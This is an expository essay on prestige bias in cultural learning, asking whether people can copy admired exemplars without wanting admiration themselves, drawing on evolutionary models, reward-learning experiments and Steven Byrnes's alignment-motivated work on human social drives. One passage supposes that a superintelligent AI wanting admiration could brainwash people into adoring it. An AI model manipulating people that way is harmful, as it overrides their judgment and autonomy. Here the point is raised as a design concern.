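# Learning from admired people without wanting to be admired

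## Prestige, copying and the wish to be admired

People learn many of their skills, tastes and rules of conduct from others, and they often choose whom to copy based on how highly other people regard that person. Researchers who study how culture passes between people call this tendency prestige bias. It raises the question of whether someone who copies admired people must also want to be admired, at least a little.

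An apprentice in a fishing village wants to build a boat that does not leak. She sees that the village's other boatbuilders go to one man when a plank will not lie flush, and that they stop talking when he talks about timber, though nobody makes them. So she goes to his yard, watches how he steams and bends his planks, and does the same with hers. She has no wish to make a name as a boatbuilder, and would be content if she launched a sound boat and the village never found out who had built it. Theories of why people copy differ on whether she could learn from him this way without wanting to be admired herself.

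### Prestige, dominance and the cues that learners use

The man in the yard is the apprentice's exemplar, the person whose behaviour a learner copies. Most research calls this person a "model" or "demonstrator". His standing in the village is prestige, which others grant freely out of respect for his skill, knowledge or success. Dominance is standing held by force or threat. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, describe it as arising where some individuals exploit their control over what others gain or lose to extract deference from them. Deference here means attention, service or yielding to another person's preferences. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) point out in *Prestige-biased social learning* that both kinds of standing bring deference. Dominance produces it through fear, and prestige through admiration.

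Whether deference is freely given or forced matters to a learner. If the builder owned the only slipway and shut out anyone who crossed him, the other men would still fall silent when he spoke, but the apprentice could not infer from their silence that the builder was skilled. Freely given deference is better evidence of skill, though imperfect. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) write in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* that prestige typically tracks a person's ability to confer benefits, which is broader than competence. A village may, for example, honour a man because he lends money and doesn't ask for it back.

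The apprentice could have ignored the village's opinion and counted the leaks in each builder's boats. That would be success bias, a preference for copying people whose good results the learner can see. But the quality of a boat takes years to show, and it depends on the owner and the weather as well as the builder. Jiménez and Mesoudi make the same point about hunting large, scattered game, where luck affects the catch so much that a few trips are little evidence of a hunter's skill. Learners can get round this difficulty with prestige bias, a preference for copying people whom others attend to, copy or defer to. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports an online quiz in which players who did not want to answer a question themselves could borrow another player's answer. Depending on the condition and the round, they could choose that player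 by score, a cue of success, or by how many times other players had copied them earlier, a cue of prestige.

"Times copied" is an example of a second-order cue, a sign that someone is worth learning from based on how others treat them. First-order cues are the person's own traits, such as age, a job title, a confident manner or a good suit. Jiménez and Mesoudi judge second-order cues much harder to fake, and note that they stay up to date because other learners keep revising whom they watch. But if everyone watches the people others are watching, a small early lead can grow. The men who gather round the builder's yard may be there partly because other men are. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) reports on experiments in which one or two people came to shape most of the decisions in many groups within minutes.

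Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, found no agreed formulation of prestige bias. Some researchers define it by first-order cues and others by second-order cues. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) warn that the phrase is a technical term. It means a preference for learning from whoever receives more attention or freely conferred deference from other learners, though an English speaker would guess that it means a preference for people of acknowledged high status. The narrower technical sense fits the apprentice, who knows only what the other men's behaviour reveals about the builder.

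### Four things that go by the name of status

Saying that the apprentice "cares about status" could mean any of four things, and some may be true of a person without the others. The same ambiguity appears in research. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review of the neuroscience, notes that almost no human brain-imaging study separates freely given deference from rank in general, so findings about rank do not automatically apply to prestige.

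Noticing whom others esteem is the least demanding of the four. It is a piece of social knowledge and doesn't imply any motive. A tax inspector who visits the village can work out within a day which builder the others respect, without learning to build anything.

Copying goes beyond noticing who is admired, and does not require it. An apprentice boatbuilder who copies her uncle because his yard is next door is learning from an exemplar without any prestige bias. She can also copy without the builder's company, by measuring the hulls on the beach at low tide while he is asleep.

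A learner may also defer to the exemplar, or please him, in order to stay near him. The apprentice sweeps up shavings, laughs at his jokes and lets him have the last word about caulking. A neighbour who wants a cheap boat may do the same and learn nothing. Jiménez and Mesoudi raise a similar possibility about experiments showing that people like prestigious individuals and would choose them as neighbours or business partners. These preferences could reflect a wish to learn from them, but could equally reflect a wish for useful allies.

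Wanting esteem is easy to confuse with having it and with wanting to do the work well. An apprentice may build such good boats that the village comes to admire her, whether she likes it or not. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) treats having status and wanting it separately: status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, people differ in how strongly they want it, and those whom others perceive as wanting it receive less. Ambition for the work is different again. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, imagine a girl who studies the best hunter in her community because she hopes to become a great hunter. She cannot tell which of his habits matter, so she copies the early start, the prayer before the shot and the extra feather on the arrow together. Her copying would look the same whether she wanted meat or renown.

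Wanting esteem itself covers two wishes. Approval-seeking is wanting particular people to think well of oneself, while prestige-seeking is wanting wide esteem, or more esteem than others have. Suppose the builder tells the apprentice that her hull is as good as his own, then dies that night without telling anyone else. She has all she wanted if she was seeking his approval, but almost nothing if she was seeking prestige, because the one witness whose word would have counted is gone. If instead the whole village praises her boat while the builder, still alive, thinks it is badly made, she has what she wanted only if she was seeking prestige.

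Psychologists draw a related distinction between a desire for status, meaning respect and admiration, and a desire for inclusion, meaning liking and acceptance. *Desperately Seeking Status* (2021) reports that the two are positively correlated but distinct, and that a person can be high in one and low in the other. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) adds that some people do not strongly crave respect and admiration, and some do not strongly crave liking and acceptance. This distinction concerns the kind of regard a person wants, whereas the one between approval-seeking and prestige-seeking concerns whose regard they want and whether it has to exceed what others get. An apprentice who longs for admiration only from her master wants something like status from one man. She could well score low on a questionnaire about standing in the community, which would not capture the wish that motivates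 her, and even a low score would not mean she had no interest in wider status.

### Whether copying needs the wish

The question is whether someone who does not want esteem can learn by noticing whom others esteem and copying those people, and if so, which kinds of learning this works for.

It is logically possible to learn from admired people without wanting to be admired. In one simulation by Nakata and colleagues, the probability that an agent copies another depends on the other agent's prestige value and on a parameter ξ, which sets the strength of the prestige bias. At ξ = 0, every agent is equally likely to be copied. Above zero, agents are more likely to copy the prestigious tenth of the population, whose prestige value is ten times everyone else's. The rule does not include how an agent wants others to see it. But the modellers built the bias in, whereas a living learner needs something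 to make the effort of seeking out a person to copy seem worthwhile.

An apprentice boatbuilder who wants a dry boat has reason to learn how to bend planks, whether or not she wants to be admired. Her reason for adopting the builder's scruples is harder to identify. Suppose he refuses to sell a hull with a hidden flaw, even to a stranger who would never trace it back to him. Adopting that scruple would cost her money and wouldn't make her own boat any drier. She might adopt it because she wants the good opinion of the builder or the village, but it is less clear whether anything else would explain it. An account of how people learn skills without wanting admiration may therefore not apply to norms.

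Deference complicates the question in a different way. Much of what an exemplar knows can't be seen from a distance. The apprentice can learn why he rejected that plank, or what he listens for when he taps the keel, only if he lets her stand beside him and explains, and people mostly do that for people they like. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) put this at the centre of their theory in *The evolution of prestige*, arguing that learners evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with their chosen exemplars to gain closeness and long interaction. Henrich and colleagues cite the anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islanders, among whom younger men attached themselves to a man with a reputation for hunting, generosity and good temper. They were "anxious to please him", gave him what presents they could, and helped him cut his canoe. Something similar happened in a 2006 study of four-person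 student project groups, which Jiménez and Mesoudi discuss. Students who rated their own expertise as low gave more help and commitment to the members they considered experts, and this exchange of help was associated with better results.

The phrase "anxious to please" fits two different motives. The apprentice might want the builder to like her only so that he will teach her, or she might value his liking for its own sake and treat the lessons as a bonus. One way to tell these motives apart would be for the builder to work on the open shore and explain every cut to whoever stood there. An apprentice with the first motive would then stop bringing presents, while one with the second would carry on. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) knew of no research that looked directly at how learners manage their closeness to prestigious people, so the ethnography does not yet show which motive apprentices have.

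A learner who wants the builder to like her only so that he will teach her still wants to be liked, and a learner who could not want even that would shut herself out of many yards. But this wish ends when the lessons end, and it gives her no reason to stay as careful as he is about hidden flaws once she has left. The harder case is the learner who does not want esteem for its own sake from anyone.

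There are three explanations for why people copy those they admire. The first, which draws on Henrich and Gil-White's theory, is that copying admired people and seeking prestige are separate adaptations, so a person can do the first without the second. The second is that copying requires no special instinct. Someone who has found that copying esteemed people tends to work will keep doing it, through the same reward learning that teaches her which shops have fresh bread. The third is that people copy those they admire because they want those people's approval. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) attributes this to an innate "Approval Reward", which a person feels when someone who matters to them seems to feel good about them.

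Byrnes studies human motives with the aim of building artificial ones. The question matters to AI designers because they may want a machine that learns its norms from people without also acquiring a drive for status. Byrnes lists status-seeking among the human traits that such a machine should probably lack. In a dialogue he writes with himself, the pessimist says this is because a superintelligent system that wanted human admiration could get it by brainwashing people into adoring it.

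## The view that copying and prestige-seeking evolved as separate adaptations

Henrich and Gil-White call their account an "information goods" theory because it treats knowledge as a good that its owner can trade. In *The evolution of prestige* they argue that prestige grew out of adaptations for improving what people learn from one another. They focus mostly on learners and discuss what exemplars want late in the argument.

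### How learners came to pay for knowledge

The argument begins with people who can already copy one another accurately. Some of them know more than others, so a learner who compares people and copies the best of them learns better techniques than one who copies whoever is nearest. Selection therefore favours learners who can make the comparison. According to Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, learners go by visible skill where they can, then by signs of success such as wealth or friends, and fall back on prestige bias when success would take too long to establish.

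An apprentice who chooses a skilled builder to copy may still copy him poorly, because the apprentice can learn much of what the builder knows only by working beside him, and the builder decides who does. Learners who helped and deferred to a skilled person would have learned more than equally observant learners who didn't, so selection favoured a disposition to ingratiate oneself with skilled people.

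Loverdo and Viciana model this exchange mathematically in *Cultural transmission and biological markets*. Their starting model has no teaching. Some agents work out a technique for themselves, gaining b but losing c in the effort, while others copy it and get a fraction l of its value. Each innovator has room for only N copiers. Copiers multiply until they do no better than innovators, at which point innovators make up a share (b − c)/(l·b·N + b − c) of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique is worth 10, working it out uses up 4, a copy is worth 8, and three people can watch any one innovator. Innovators then settle at a fifth of the population. They have room for three-fifths of it, but four-fifths want to copy, so one would-be copier in four finds nobody to learn from. Because places are scarce, innovators can demand something in return for them. When Loverdo and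 Viciana add teaching to the model, innovators trade privileged access to their skills for deference.

Once many learners help skilled people in this way, everyone else can see whom they help. A newcomer who notices five people carrying one man's timber can start by learning from him, without judging any boats herself. Henrich and Gil-White think this is how people came to prefer exemplars who seem generally popular. Evolutionary simulations by Thomas Morgan's group at Arizona State University, described by ASU News, also favoured agents who followed prestige. Chellappoo (2021) questions whether the preference is an evolved bias at all, arguing that ordinary goal-directed choice may explain some of the evidence for it equally well.

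The process described so far doesn't require anyone to want prestige. But once deference is common, people who receive it gain help, gifts and influence. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that high social rank is associated with reproductive success in many societies. Selection can then favour people who display their competence and enjoy being admired. The wish to receive deference is therefore an exemplar's trait, separate from the learner's traits of ranking people, copying them, deferring to them in return for access, and noticing whom others defer to.

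The order in which copying and prestige-seeking could evolve supports the claim that they are separate adaptations. Ranking others and copying them would be useful even in a population where nobody cared about admiration, but selection could not favour a desire for freely given deference until people had begun to give it. However, the first copiers may well have cared about dominance, another kind of rank. On Henrich and Gil-White's account, as Jiménez and Mesoudi summarise it, dominance is older than our species and we share it with other primates. The desire for prestige could be that older desire for rank, now directed at freely given deference. Copying would still have a separate origin, but prestige-seeking would be less of a new adaptation than the simplest version of the theory suggests.

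### What the exemplar gains by sharing

It isn't obvious why an exemplar should let others learn from him, since doing so gives something away. In *From information free-riding to information sharing*, Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues (2025) compare three strategies. Open innovators incur a cost c to invent something worth b, then let everyone use it. Closed innovators incur the same cost plus a further cost d to keep the invention secret. Non-innovators invent nothing and copy whatever is public. Open innovators also receive a return x for sharing, which the basic model does not explain.

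Everyone benefits equally from a public invention, so b cancels out when open innovators are compared with non-innovators. Openness therefore spreads among non-innovators only if x is greater than c, however useful the invention is. If secrecy always works, openness beats it only if x is also greater than b − d. With b at 0.2, c at 0.1 and d at 0.05, a return of 0.2 is enough. If knowledge then accumulates, b rises and hoarding becomes the better strategy again. Hoarding is fairly common in real societies. Mesoudi and colleagues mention expert adze-makers in West Papua who teach only their sons or nephews, and medieval Venice, which banned its glassmakers from leaving.

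Deference is a natural candidate for x. The learner in this model, the non-innovator, collects b from every public invention but receives no x, so her gain doesn't depend on anyone thinking well of her. The theory of separate adaptations requires this result, but the model produces it easily because it lets her copy public knowledge without giving anything up or needing the builder to grant her access.

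x does not have to be esteem, either. Mesoudi and colleagues examine three mechanisms that could supply it: kin selection, partner choice and competition between cultural groups. An adze-maker who teaches his nephew benefits a relative, and he may not care what the rest of the village thinks of him. In the model, selection may therefore favour exemplars who like admiration, but exemplars can share their skills without liking it.

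### What a crowd of admirers tells a newcomer

A small calculation shows how much a learner can gain from other people's deference. The numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose that skill at boatbuilding varies across builders with a standard deviation of 1, and that anyone who inspects a builder's work judges his skill with an error whose standard deviation is 2. One person's judgment is then mostly noise. If n people judge independently, and the apprentice can infer their average opinion from how they treat the builder, their errors partly cancel. The correlation between this cue and the builder's true skill is

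1/√(1 + 4/n)

which is about 0.45 for one observer and 0.91 for twenty.

An apprentice who looks once at the work of each of ten builders in her district and picks the one who seems best will get, on average, a builder 0.69 standard deviations above the mean in skill, if skill and errors in judging it are normally distributed. If she instead picks the builder whom twenty independent observers rate highest, the average rises to 1.40.

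But if most of the twenty went to the yard because others had gone, they share each other's mistakes. When the correlation between any two observers' errors reaches about 0.47, twenty observers provide only as much information as two independent ones. The cue's correlation with skill drops to 0.58, and the builder she chooses will be, on average, only 0.89 standard deviations above the mean. That is still better than she would do by trusting her own single look. She might not realise how much she had lost, though, because twenty men in a yard look much the same whether they came separately or followed one another in. If nobody inspected the boats, the crowd's behaviour would contain no information about skill.

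The formula has no term for the apprentice's ambition. A learner who wants to become a great builder and one who only wants a dry boat can benefit equally from the same cue. Each needs some reason to act on what she learns, but wanting a dry boat is enough. The formula also leaves out what an apprentice must give in return for a place in the yard, and the theory is less secure on that point.

### When prestige comes apart from skill

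Nakata and colleagues built two simulations to test whether the kind of cue learners follow matters. Each has 100 agents, and each agent holds one of two cultural traits. At every step, an agent picks someone to copy, favoring the prestigious, and its trait may then change at random. In the simulation with first-order cues, prestige is fixed, and the same ten agents are equally prestigious throughout. In the one with second-order cues, everyone starts equal, and an agent's prestige is the number of times agents have already picked it. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, for 1,000 steps.

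When random changes were rare (a rate of 0.0005), the results were much the same whether prestige was fixed or came from being copied. One trait soon took over almost the whole population, and occasionally the other replaced it. At a rate of 0.01, neither trait usually became prevalent when prestige was fixed, but when it came from being copied, a trait could still take over and then abruptly lose its place. At the strongest preference for prestige tested, the share of agents holding a trait sometimes changed by 80 percentage points or more in a single step.

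Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality. Ten equally prestigious agents dilute one another's influence, but when a few agents hold most of the prestige, a random change in one of them can shift the population. They suggest that a fixed but unequal distribution of prestige could produce similar results, which would mean that prestige doesn't need to change over time.

In these simulations, neither trait is better than the other and no agent is more skilled than another, so the results cannot show when prestige diverges from skill. They do show that when people follow those who already have followers, attention can concentrate on very few people without merit playing any part. Such attention reflects few independent judgments. Nakata and colleagues point out that earlier models assume a link between prestige and success, or its absence, without explaining how the link arises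 or breaks down. They say a model would need second-order cues to study this, and they list payoffs from traits among the features their own model still lacks.

Field studies reviewed by Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest other ways the link can weaken. When researchers asked the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon to name the important men in their village, 72% of nominations went to holders of formal positions, and the number of nominations a man received for his personal qualities did not correlate with his knowledge of medicinal plants. In another study of the Tsimane, good hunters received more respect but had no more influence over village disputes, where schooling and fluent Spanish mattered. The researchers suspected that people still respected hunting even though it had become less important. Evidence from the Hadza of Tanzania fits the theory better, since hunters with higher reputations did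 better on three of four direct tests, including archery and knowledge of animal calls. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say convincingly whether prestige tracks skill, partly because several studies measured prestige badly. Asking who is "important", for instance, mixes prestige with power.

If the link is weak, the apprentice will learn worse boatbuilding, just as she would if she were ambitious. Copying itself is a greater threat to the separation. Nakata and colleagues describe a model by Ihara in which people who seek prestige gain it but have fewer children as a result. Prestige-seeking spreads anyway because others pick it up when they imitate prestigious people. An apprentice could arrive at the yard with no interest in being admired and acquire that interest from the builder, along with his way of holding an adze. So even if copying and prestige-seeking evolved separately,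 one can lead to the other within a person's life.

### Whether pleasing the exemplar is a means or a drive

Deference gains a learner access only if it pleases the person who receives it. The apprentice must notice whether the builder is pleased and try something else if he isn't, so in some sense she has to care how he responds. Henrich and Gil-White write that learners evolved "dispositions" to ingratiate themselves "so as to gain close proximity", and Jiménez and Mesoudi write that admirers defer "in order to gain access". These phrases describe what the behaviour achieves, and perhaps why selection favoured it, but they leave open what the learner wants. She may defer for some reason other than access, just as people like sugar because it fed their ancestors but rarely eat cake to avoid starving.

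The apprentice's care could be only a means to lessons, or it could be a drive, meaning that she finds the builder's approval rewarding in itself. There are two reasons to expect selection to have produced a drive. First, she may sweep the yard for a season before he teaches her anything, and a learner who found his approval rewarding would keep going without having to calculate whether the wait was worthwhile. Second, places are limited, as in Loverdo and Viciana's model, so the builder can choose among applicants, and he may prefer someone whose warmth continues when he isn't looking.

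But a drive could also keep her sweeping after she had learned everything he knew, and it would make her easy to exploit. Chudek and colleagues imagine a successful hunter who tells his admirers that the secret of success is to give him half of their meat. They discuss a proposal that learners evolved to guard against such exploitation by doubting claims that a person's own actions do not support. This would help the apprentice reject bad advice, but she might still give too much in return for good advice.

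The theory is compatible with both possibilities, which have different consequences for a learner who does not care about anyone's regard. If deference is only a means, she can still defer as a tactic, as a person with no interest in small talk can make some at a job interview. If ingratiation depends on a drive she lacks, she would do badly with exemplars who expect her to win their favor. She could still use the crowd to choose the builder and watch him from the beach, since neither requires her to please him, but her copy would be poorer.

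Even a strong drive to please the builder would be a wish for his approval, not for prestige. Running errands for him might lower the learner's standing among people who saw it. Henrich and Gil-White's theory therefore gives good reason to separate copying from the wish for wide esteem, but much weaker reason to separate it from the wish for one person's approval. If the drive to please exists, it could be how selection led learners to give something in return for access, in which case the first and third explanations of copying would both be partly right.

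### Deference as repayment for other benefits

The men who defer to the builder may have reasons unrelated to his knowledge. A rival account holds that people grant status to those who benefit them, whether through knowledge or in other ways. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) provides some of the best evidence for this broader view. In the study, 2,751 people in 14 nations, most of them students, rated how much 240 traits, acts and events would raise or lower a person's status among peers. These included being physically strong, being unreliable and doing work for charity. Separate groups of Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

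In a model that used all four judgments to predict status, ability and willingness to confer benefits both had clear positive effects, with standardised coefficients between about 0.28 and 0.60. Ability to harm had a small effect on men's status (0.11) and no reliable effect on women's. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect on either. Together the four judgments accounted for 90% of the variance in status.

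These results count against the idea that intimidation alone earns lasting status, but they do not show that people defer in order to learn. The raters who assessed ability to benefit others judged whether someone was likely to be an asset or a liability to the people nearby. Those who assessed willingness judged whether the person would sacrifice their own welfare for others. A good teacher would score well on these measures, but so would a generous moneylender. Durkee and colleagues list teaching alongside leading collective action, making useful products and coordinating defence. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich add that traits that help a person dominate can sometimes benefit others, so a strong man who protects the village may earn prestige for it. Durkee and colleagues compared benefits with harm, but did not compare knowledge with other benefits. They also relied on American judgments of what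 is beneficial, and on reactions to descriptions instead of deference to actual people.

If deference does repay benefits in general, prestige-seeking probably evolved as an incentive to be useful, and its connection with learning is looser than Henrich and Gil-White suppose. That would make copying and prestige-seeking more separate in origin, if anything. It would also make prestige a worse guide to skill. In the illustration, suppose that people defer according to a builder's skill plus some unrelated usefulness, such as lending money, which varies as much as skill does. The correlation between deference and skill becomes 1/√(2 + 4/n). With twenty independent observers it is 0.67 instead of 0.91, and no number of observers can raise it above 0.71, because adding observers averages out their mistakes about the builder but not the effect of the loans. The apprentice would do better to give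 more weight to deference from other boatbuilders than to deference from the builder's debtors.

The rival account also changes what the apprentice's presents to the builder might mean. If she kept bringing them after he had opened his lessons to everyone, she might value his approval for its own sake, but she might also feel obliged to him for earlier lessons.

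## The view that ordinary reward learning is enough

In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, natural selection produced a preference for copying skilled and popular people. A simpler possibility is that the apprentice learned this preference from experience, as she learned which dogs in the village bite. She would then need no motive for copying beyond those she already had, such as wanting a dry boat.

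### Copying by habit and copying by rule

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes this case in *Who Knows?* (2016). Biologists often describe animals as following rules such as "copy when uncertain" or "copy the most successful". Heyes argues that scientists know these rules but the animals don't, just as planets move in ellipses without knowing any geometry. She argues that the behaviour comes from associative learning, the general process by which an animal links events that tend to occur together. This process works the same way whether the event is a flash of light or a neighbour finding food. Heyes thinks it also explains much of the copying people do.

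One of her examples is an experiment on frog-eating bats. The bats first learned to find food at a loudspeaker playing one sound. Later they could also find food at a second loudspeaker playing a different sound, and the experimenters released some of them with another bat that had learned to feed there. For some of the accompanied bats, the first sound still led to food every time, and for others only half the time. Those that found food only half the time came to prefer the new sound, as if they were following the rule "copy when dissatisfied". But when the experimenters played the new sound by itself, both groups were equally likely to approach it. Disappointment seems to have made the old sound less attractive without making the bats keener to copy. The companion also mattered, since bats that had the same disappointment but no companion still preferred the old sound.

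Heyes also points out that octopuses and red-footed tortoises can learn from others in the laboratory. Because these animals live mostly alone, they are unlikely to have evolved a special ability for it. Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, adds that an animal's early and recent experience predicts how much it relies on others, so differences in copying need not reflect evolved differences.

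Heyes extends the argument to children under four or five, including their tendency to copy prestigious people. This is plausible, because a child who looks where adults look will see more of the people adults watch, and will probably learn more from them, without having any idea of prestige.

Older learners can also follow rules, as a cook does when she waits for the oil to heat because she knows it should be hot before the food goes in. Heyes argues that people teach one another similar rules about whom to copy. One of her examples, to copy the boatbuilder with the largest fleet, would suit the apprentice. If people learn these rules from others, the rules should differ between cultures and appear fairly late in childhood. Heyes cites evidence that Fijians are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. *Children transition from simple associations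 to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* (2022) places the shift to explicit reasoning between the ages of four and eight.

A taught rule can draw on more experience than any one learner has. The apprentice may never discover that the twenty men in the builder's yard followed one another in, but her aunt can warn her about crowds. In one experiment that Heyes describes, people copied popular choices when they could see what others had earned, and unpopular choices when they couldn't. She suggests that they had learned to distrust a majority whose members might be copying one another. The apprentice still needs a reason to listen to her aunt, but her aunt's record of useful advice would be enough.

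### Learning from results whom to copy

Reinforcement learning is the formal version of learning from results. The learner keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is. After trying an action and getting a result r, she revises the estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap she corrects with each update. She then tends to choose actions with higher estimates but sometimes tries others.

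*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) applies the same idea to the signs that accompany an action. In this model, a learner estimates an action's value by adding up its features, each multiplied by a learned weight. If the action is pressing a button, the features might include the button's colour and the share of other people who pressed it. After each result, she adjusts the weights of all the features that were present. The weight on other people's choices rises if those choices have predicted good results, so she follows the majority, but it becomes negative if they have predicted bad results, so she avoids what the majority chooses.

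The researchers tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants chose 50 times between two coloured squares, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw choices attributed to 100 earlier players but generated by a computer. For some participants the majority favoured the better square, and for others the worse one. Everyone then chose between two new colours that paid off equally often. On the first of these choices, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen a misleading one.

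The effect also carried over to a different kind of task. In the fifth experiment, participants estimated how many items were on a screen, saw another person's estimate, and could then revise their own. Those who had learned from a reliable majority moved further towards the other person's estimate, with a median influence score of 0.36 against 0.27. Similarly, the apprentice has probably never chosen a boatbuilder before, but years of buying fish from the stall with the longest queue could have taught her to follow other people's choices in general.

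The last experiment examined whether people learn about others' choices and about colours through a single process. Associative learning theory implies that when two cues predict the same reward, they share the credit, so the learner values each less. Consistent with this, participants later preferred a highly rewarded colour that they had learned about alone to an equally rewarded colour that had appeared alongside other people's choices. A separate social learning system would not obviously produce this competition between cues.

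None of this rules out inherited biases. In the version of the model that generally fitted best, participants gave social information some initial weight before they had any experience of the task. *Social learning through associative processes* (2019) proposes a similar compromise, in which evolution adjusts what animals notice and find rewarding but leaves the learning process general. A slight inborn tendency to follow a crowd would still be very different from a wish to be admired.

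The evidence about prestige has a larger gap. Participants saw how many people had chosen an option, or how much those people had earned, but they did not see anyone defer to anyone else. In simulations, agents that began with no knowledge learned to copy others with a good overall record, but that is success bias, not a preference for prestige. Schultner and colleagues leave to future research whether people learn to prefer prestigious exemplars in the same way. The arithmetic would work just as well if the feature were the number of men standing in a builder's yard, but applying it to prestige is so far an extrapolation.

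### When another person's choice works like a reward

In Schultner and colleagues' model, a learner has to find out whether other people's choices are worth following. An earlier proposal, called value shaping, starts from the idea that seeing someone choose an action is itself like getting a small reward for it. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, write the rule as

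Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ[1 − Q(d)]

where d is the action the exemplar chose and αᵢ is the imitation learning rate. This is the ordinary learning rule with the result fixed at 1, as though the learner had tried the action herself and won. In the version that fitted best, the value of the other option also falls.

They compared value shaping with three other rules. Under the baseline rule, a learner learns only from her own results. Under decision biasing, seeing the exemplar make a choice makes her more likely to make the same choice next time, but doesn't change how good she thinks it is, so the influence soon passes. Under model-based imitation, which is more demanding, she works out what the exemplar values from his choices, keeps that estimate separate from her own, and consults it when she decides.

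Players in the experiments chose repeatedly between two symbols, each of which could win or lose a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment, with 24 players, and 60% in the second, with 44. Between their own turns, players saw choices that they believed another participant was making, but never whether those choices won. A computer actually made these choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time when it played a skilled exemplar and 20% when it played an unskilled one. The experimenters told players that each symbol had the same value for them as for the other participant, and that the two were not competing.

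Players sometimes saw several demonstrations in a row and sometimes made several choices of their own, which helped distinguish the rules. If demonstrations only bias the next decision, their influence should shrink between the first choice after a demonstration and the second. The players' choices did not fit that prediction. Value shaping and model-based imitation both fit the choices better, and value shaping fit best.

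When the exemplar was skilled, value shaping best described an estimated 90% of players in the first experiment and all of them in the second. When the exemplar was unskilled, the baseline rule fit best, meaning that players mostly ignored the exemplar. Najar and colleagues then reanalysed data from 302 people in an earlier study, where the exemplars' choices came from real players and the odds kept drifting. Value shaping again fit best of the four rules, but it best described only an estimated 53% of players.

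Players could tell a skilled exemplar from an unskilled one even though they never saw his results. Najar and colleagues suggest that they judged him by whether he agreed with them. In their extended model, the imitation rate rises when the exemplar picks the symbol the learner already thinks is better, and falls when he picks the other. This model fitted better than one with a constant rate. Judging by agreement works well for a learner who is already roughly right, but an apprentice with a firm and mistaken belief about timber would trust the builder less each time the builder did the right thing.

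Reputation can help people choose whom to copy when agreement doesn't. In the larger dataset, the exemplars were closer in skill, choosing correctly about 84% and 60% of the time. Players copied the better one more only if they had seen the exemplar's score on an intelligence test. That score is a first-order cue, so the result shows that information about a person can change how much others copy him, but not that deference does.

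To see how value shaping works, suppose the apprentice can either steam a plank or soak it in cold water before bending it. Both methods start with a value of 0. A plank that bends well counts as 1 and one that cracks counts as −1. Her imitation rate is 0.2 and her rate for learning from her own results is 0.4. All these numbers are invented, but the second rate is higher because players in all three datasets gave more weight to their own results.

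| Trial | What happens | New value of steaming | Chance that she steams the next plank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The builder steams a plank | 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.20 | 65% |
| 2 | The builder steams another | 0.20 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.36 | 75% |
| 3 | She steams one herself and it cracks | 0.36 + 0.4 × (−1 − 0.36) = −0.18 | 37% |

The chances come from the formula 1/(1 + e^(−3V)), where V is the value of steaming minus the value of soaking, and the 3 sets how closely her choices follow her estimates. If her plank had bent well, the value would have risen to 0.62 and the chance to 86%. Neither calculation includes the builder's opinion of her, or anyone else's, and the builder need not know that she is watching.

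It is less clear what the players in these experiments learned. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) points out that players who saw someone choose a symbol might have concluded only that it was a good way to get money, without coming to value the symbol itself. The difference hardly matters for an apprentice who wants a dry boat, because believing that steaming works is reason enough to steam. It would matter for a habit that brought the builder nothing.

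Schultner and colleagues also tested value shaping on their own data, and their model fit participants' choices better in every experiment. Their tasks required people to carry trust or distrust of others over to new options, which suits a model that learns how much weight to give other people's choices. The two models differ in how reward learning handles those choices, but neither requires the learner to want anyone's esteem.

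### Byrnes's route from admiration to imitation

The experiments leave out admiration. Players had no reason to feel strongly about a stranger who picked symbols, whereas the apprentice may think the builder is marvellous. In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), Byrnes tried to explain how that feeling could lead to copying. He doubted that people have an innate drive specifically to imitate successful people, and thought such imitation was partly a special case of a much more general feature of how brains assign valence. Valence is his term for how attractive or unattractive a thought is, and so how strongly it moves a person to act on it.

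His example is Beth, a teenage fan who meets Alice, a pop singer. Beth will never see Alice again and isn't trying to win her favour. Yet as soon as Alice mentions a bar she wants to go to, Beth feels that it must be wonderful.

A few months later Byrnes set out the steps and called them "Path 1". I admire Alice, so the thought of her has positive valence. Alice does X, so I often think of X and Alice together. Thoughts that keep occurring together come to share their valence, so X begins to seem good and I want to do it. Byrnes attributed this to temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a thought gains value from what comes right after it. He said this path does not involve a drive to feel liked or admired. In his "Path 2", by contrast, I do X because Alice will then think better of me.

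Byrnes withdrew Path 1 in May 2025, writing, "I changed my mind, I don't think this pathway is real." If it were real, it would be a nearly ideal answer to whether copying needs the wish for esteem. It would explain why people copy those they admire in particular, and it would cover clothes and slang as well as useful skills.

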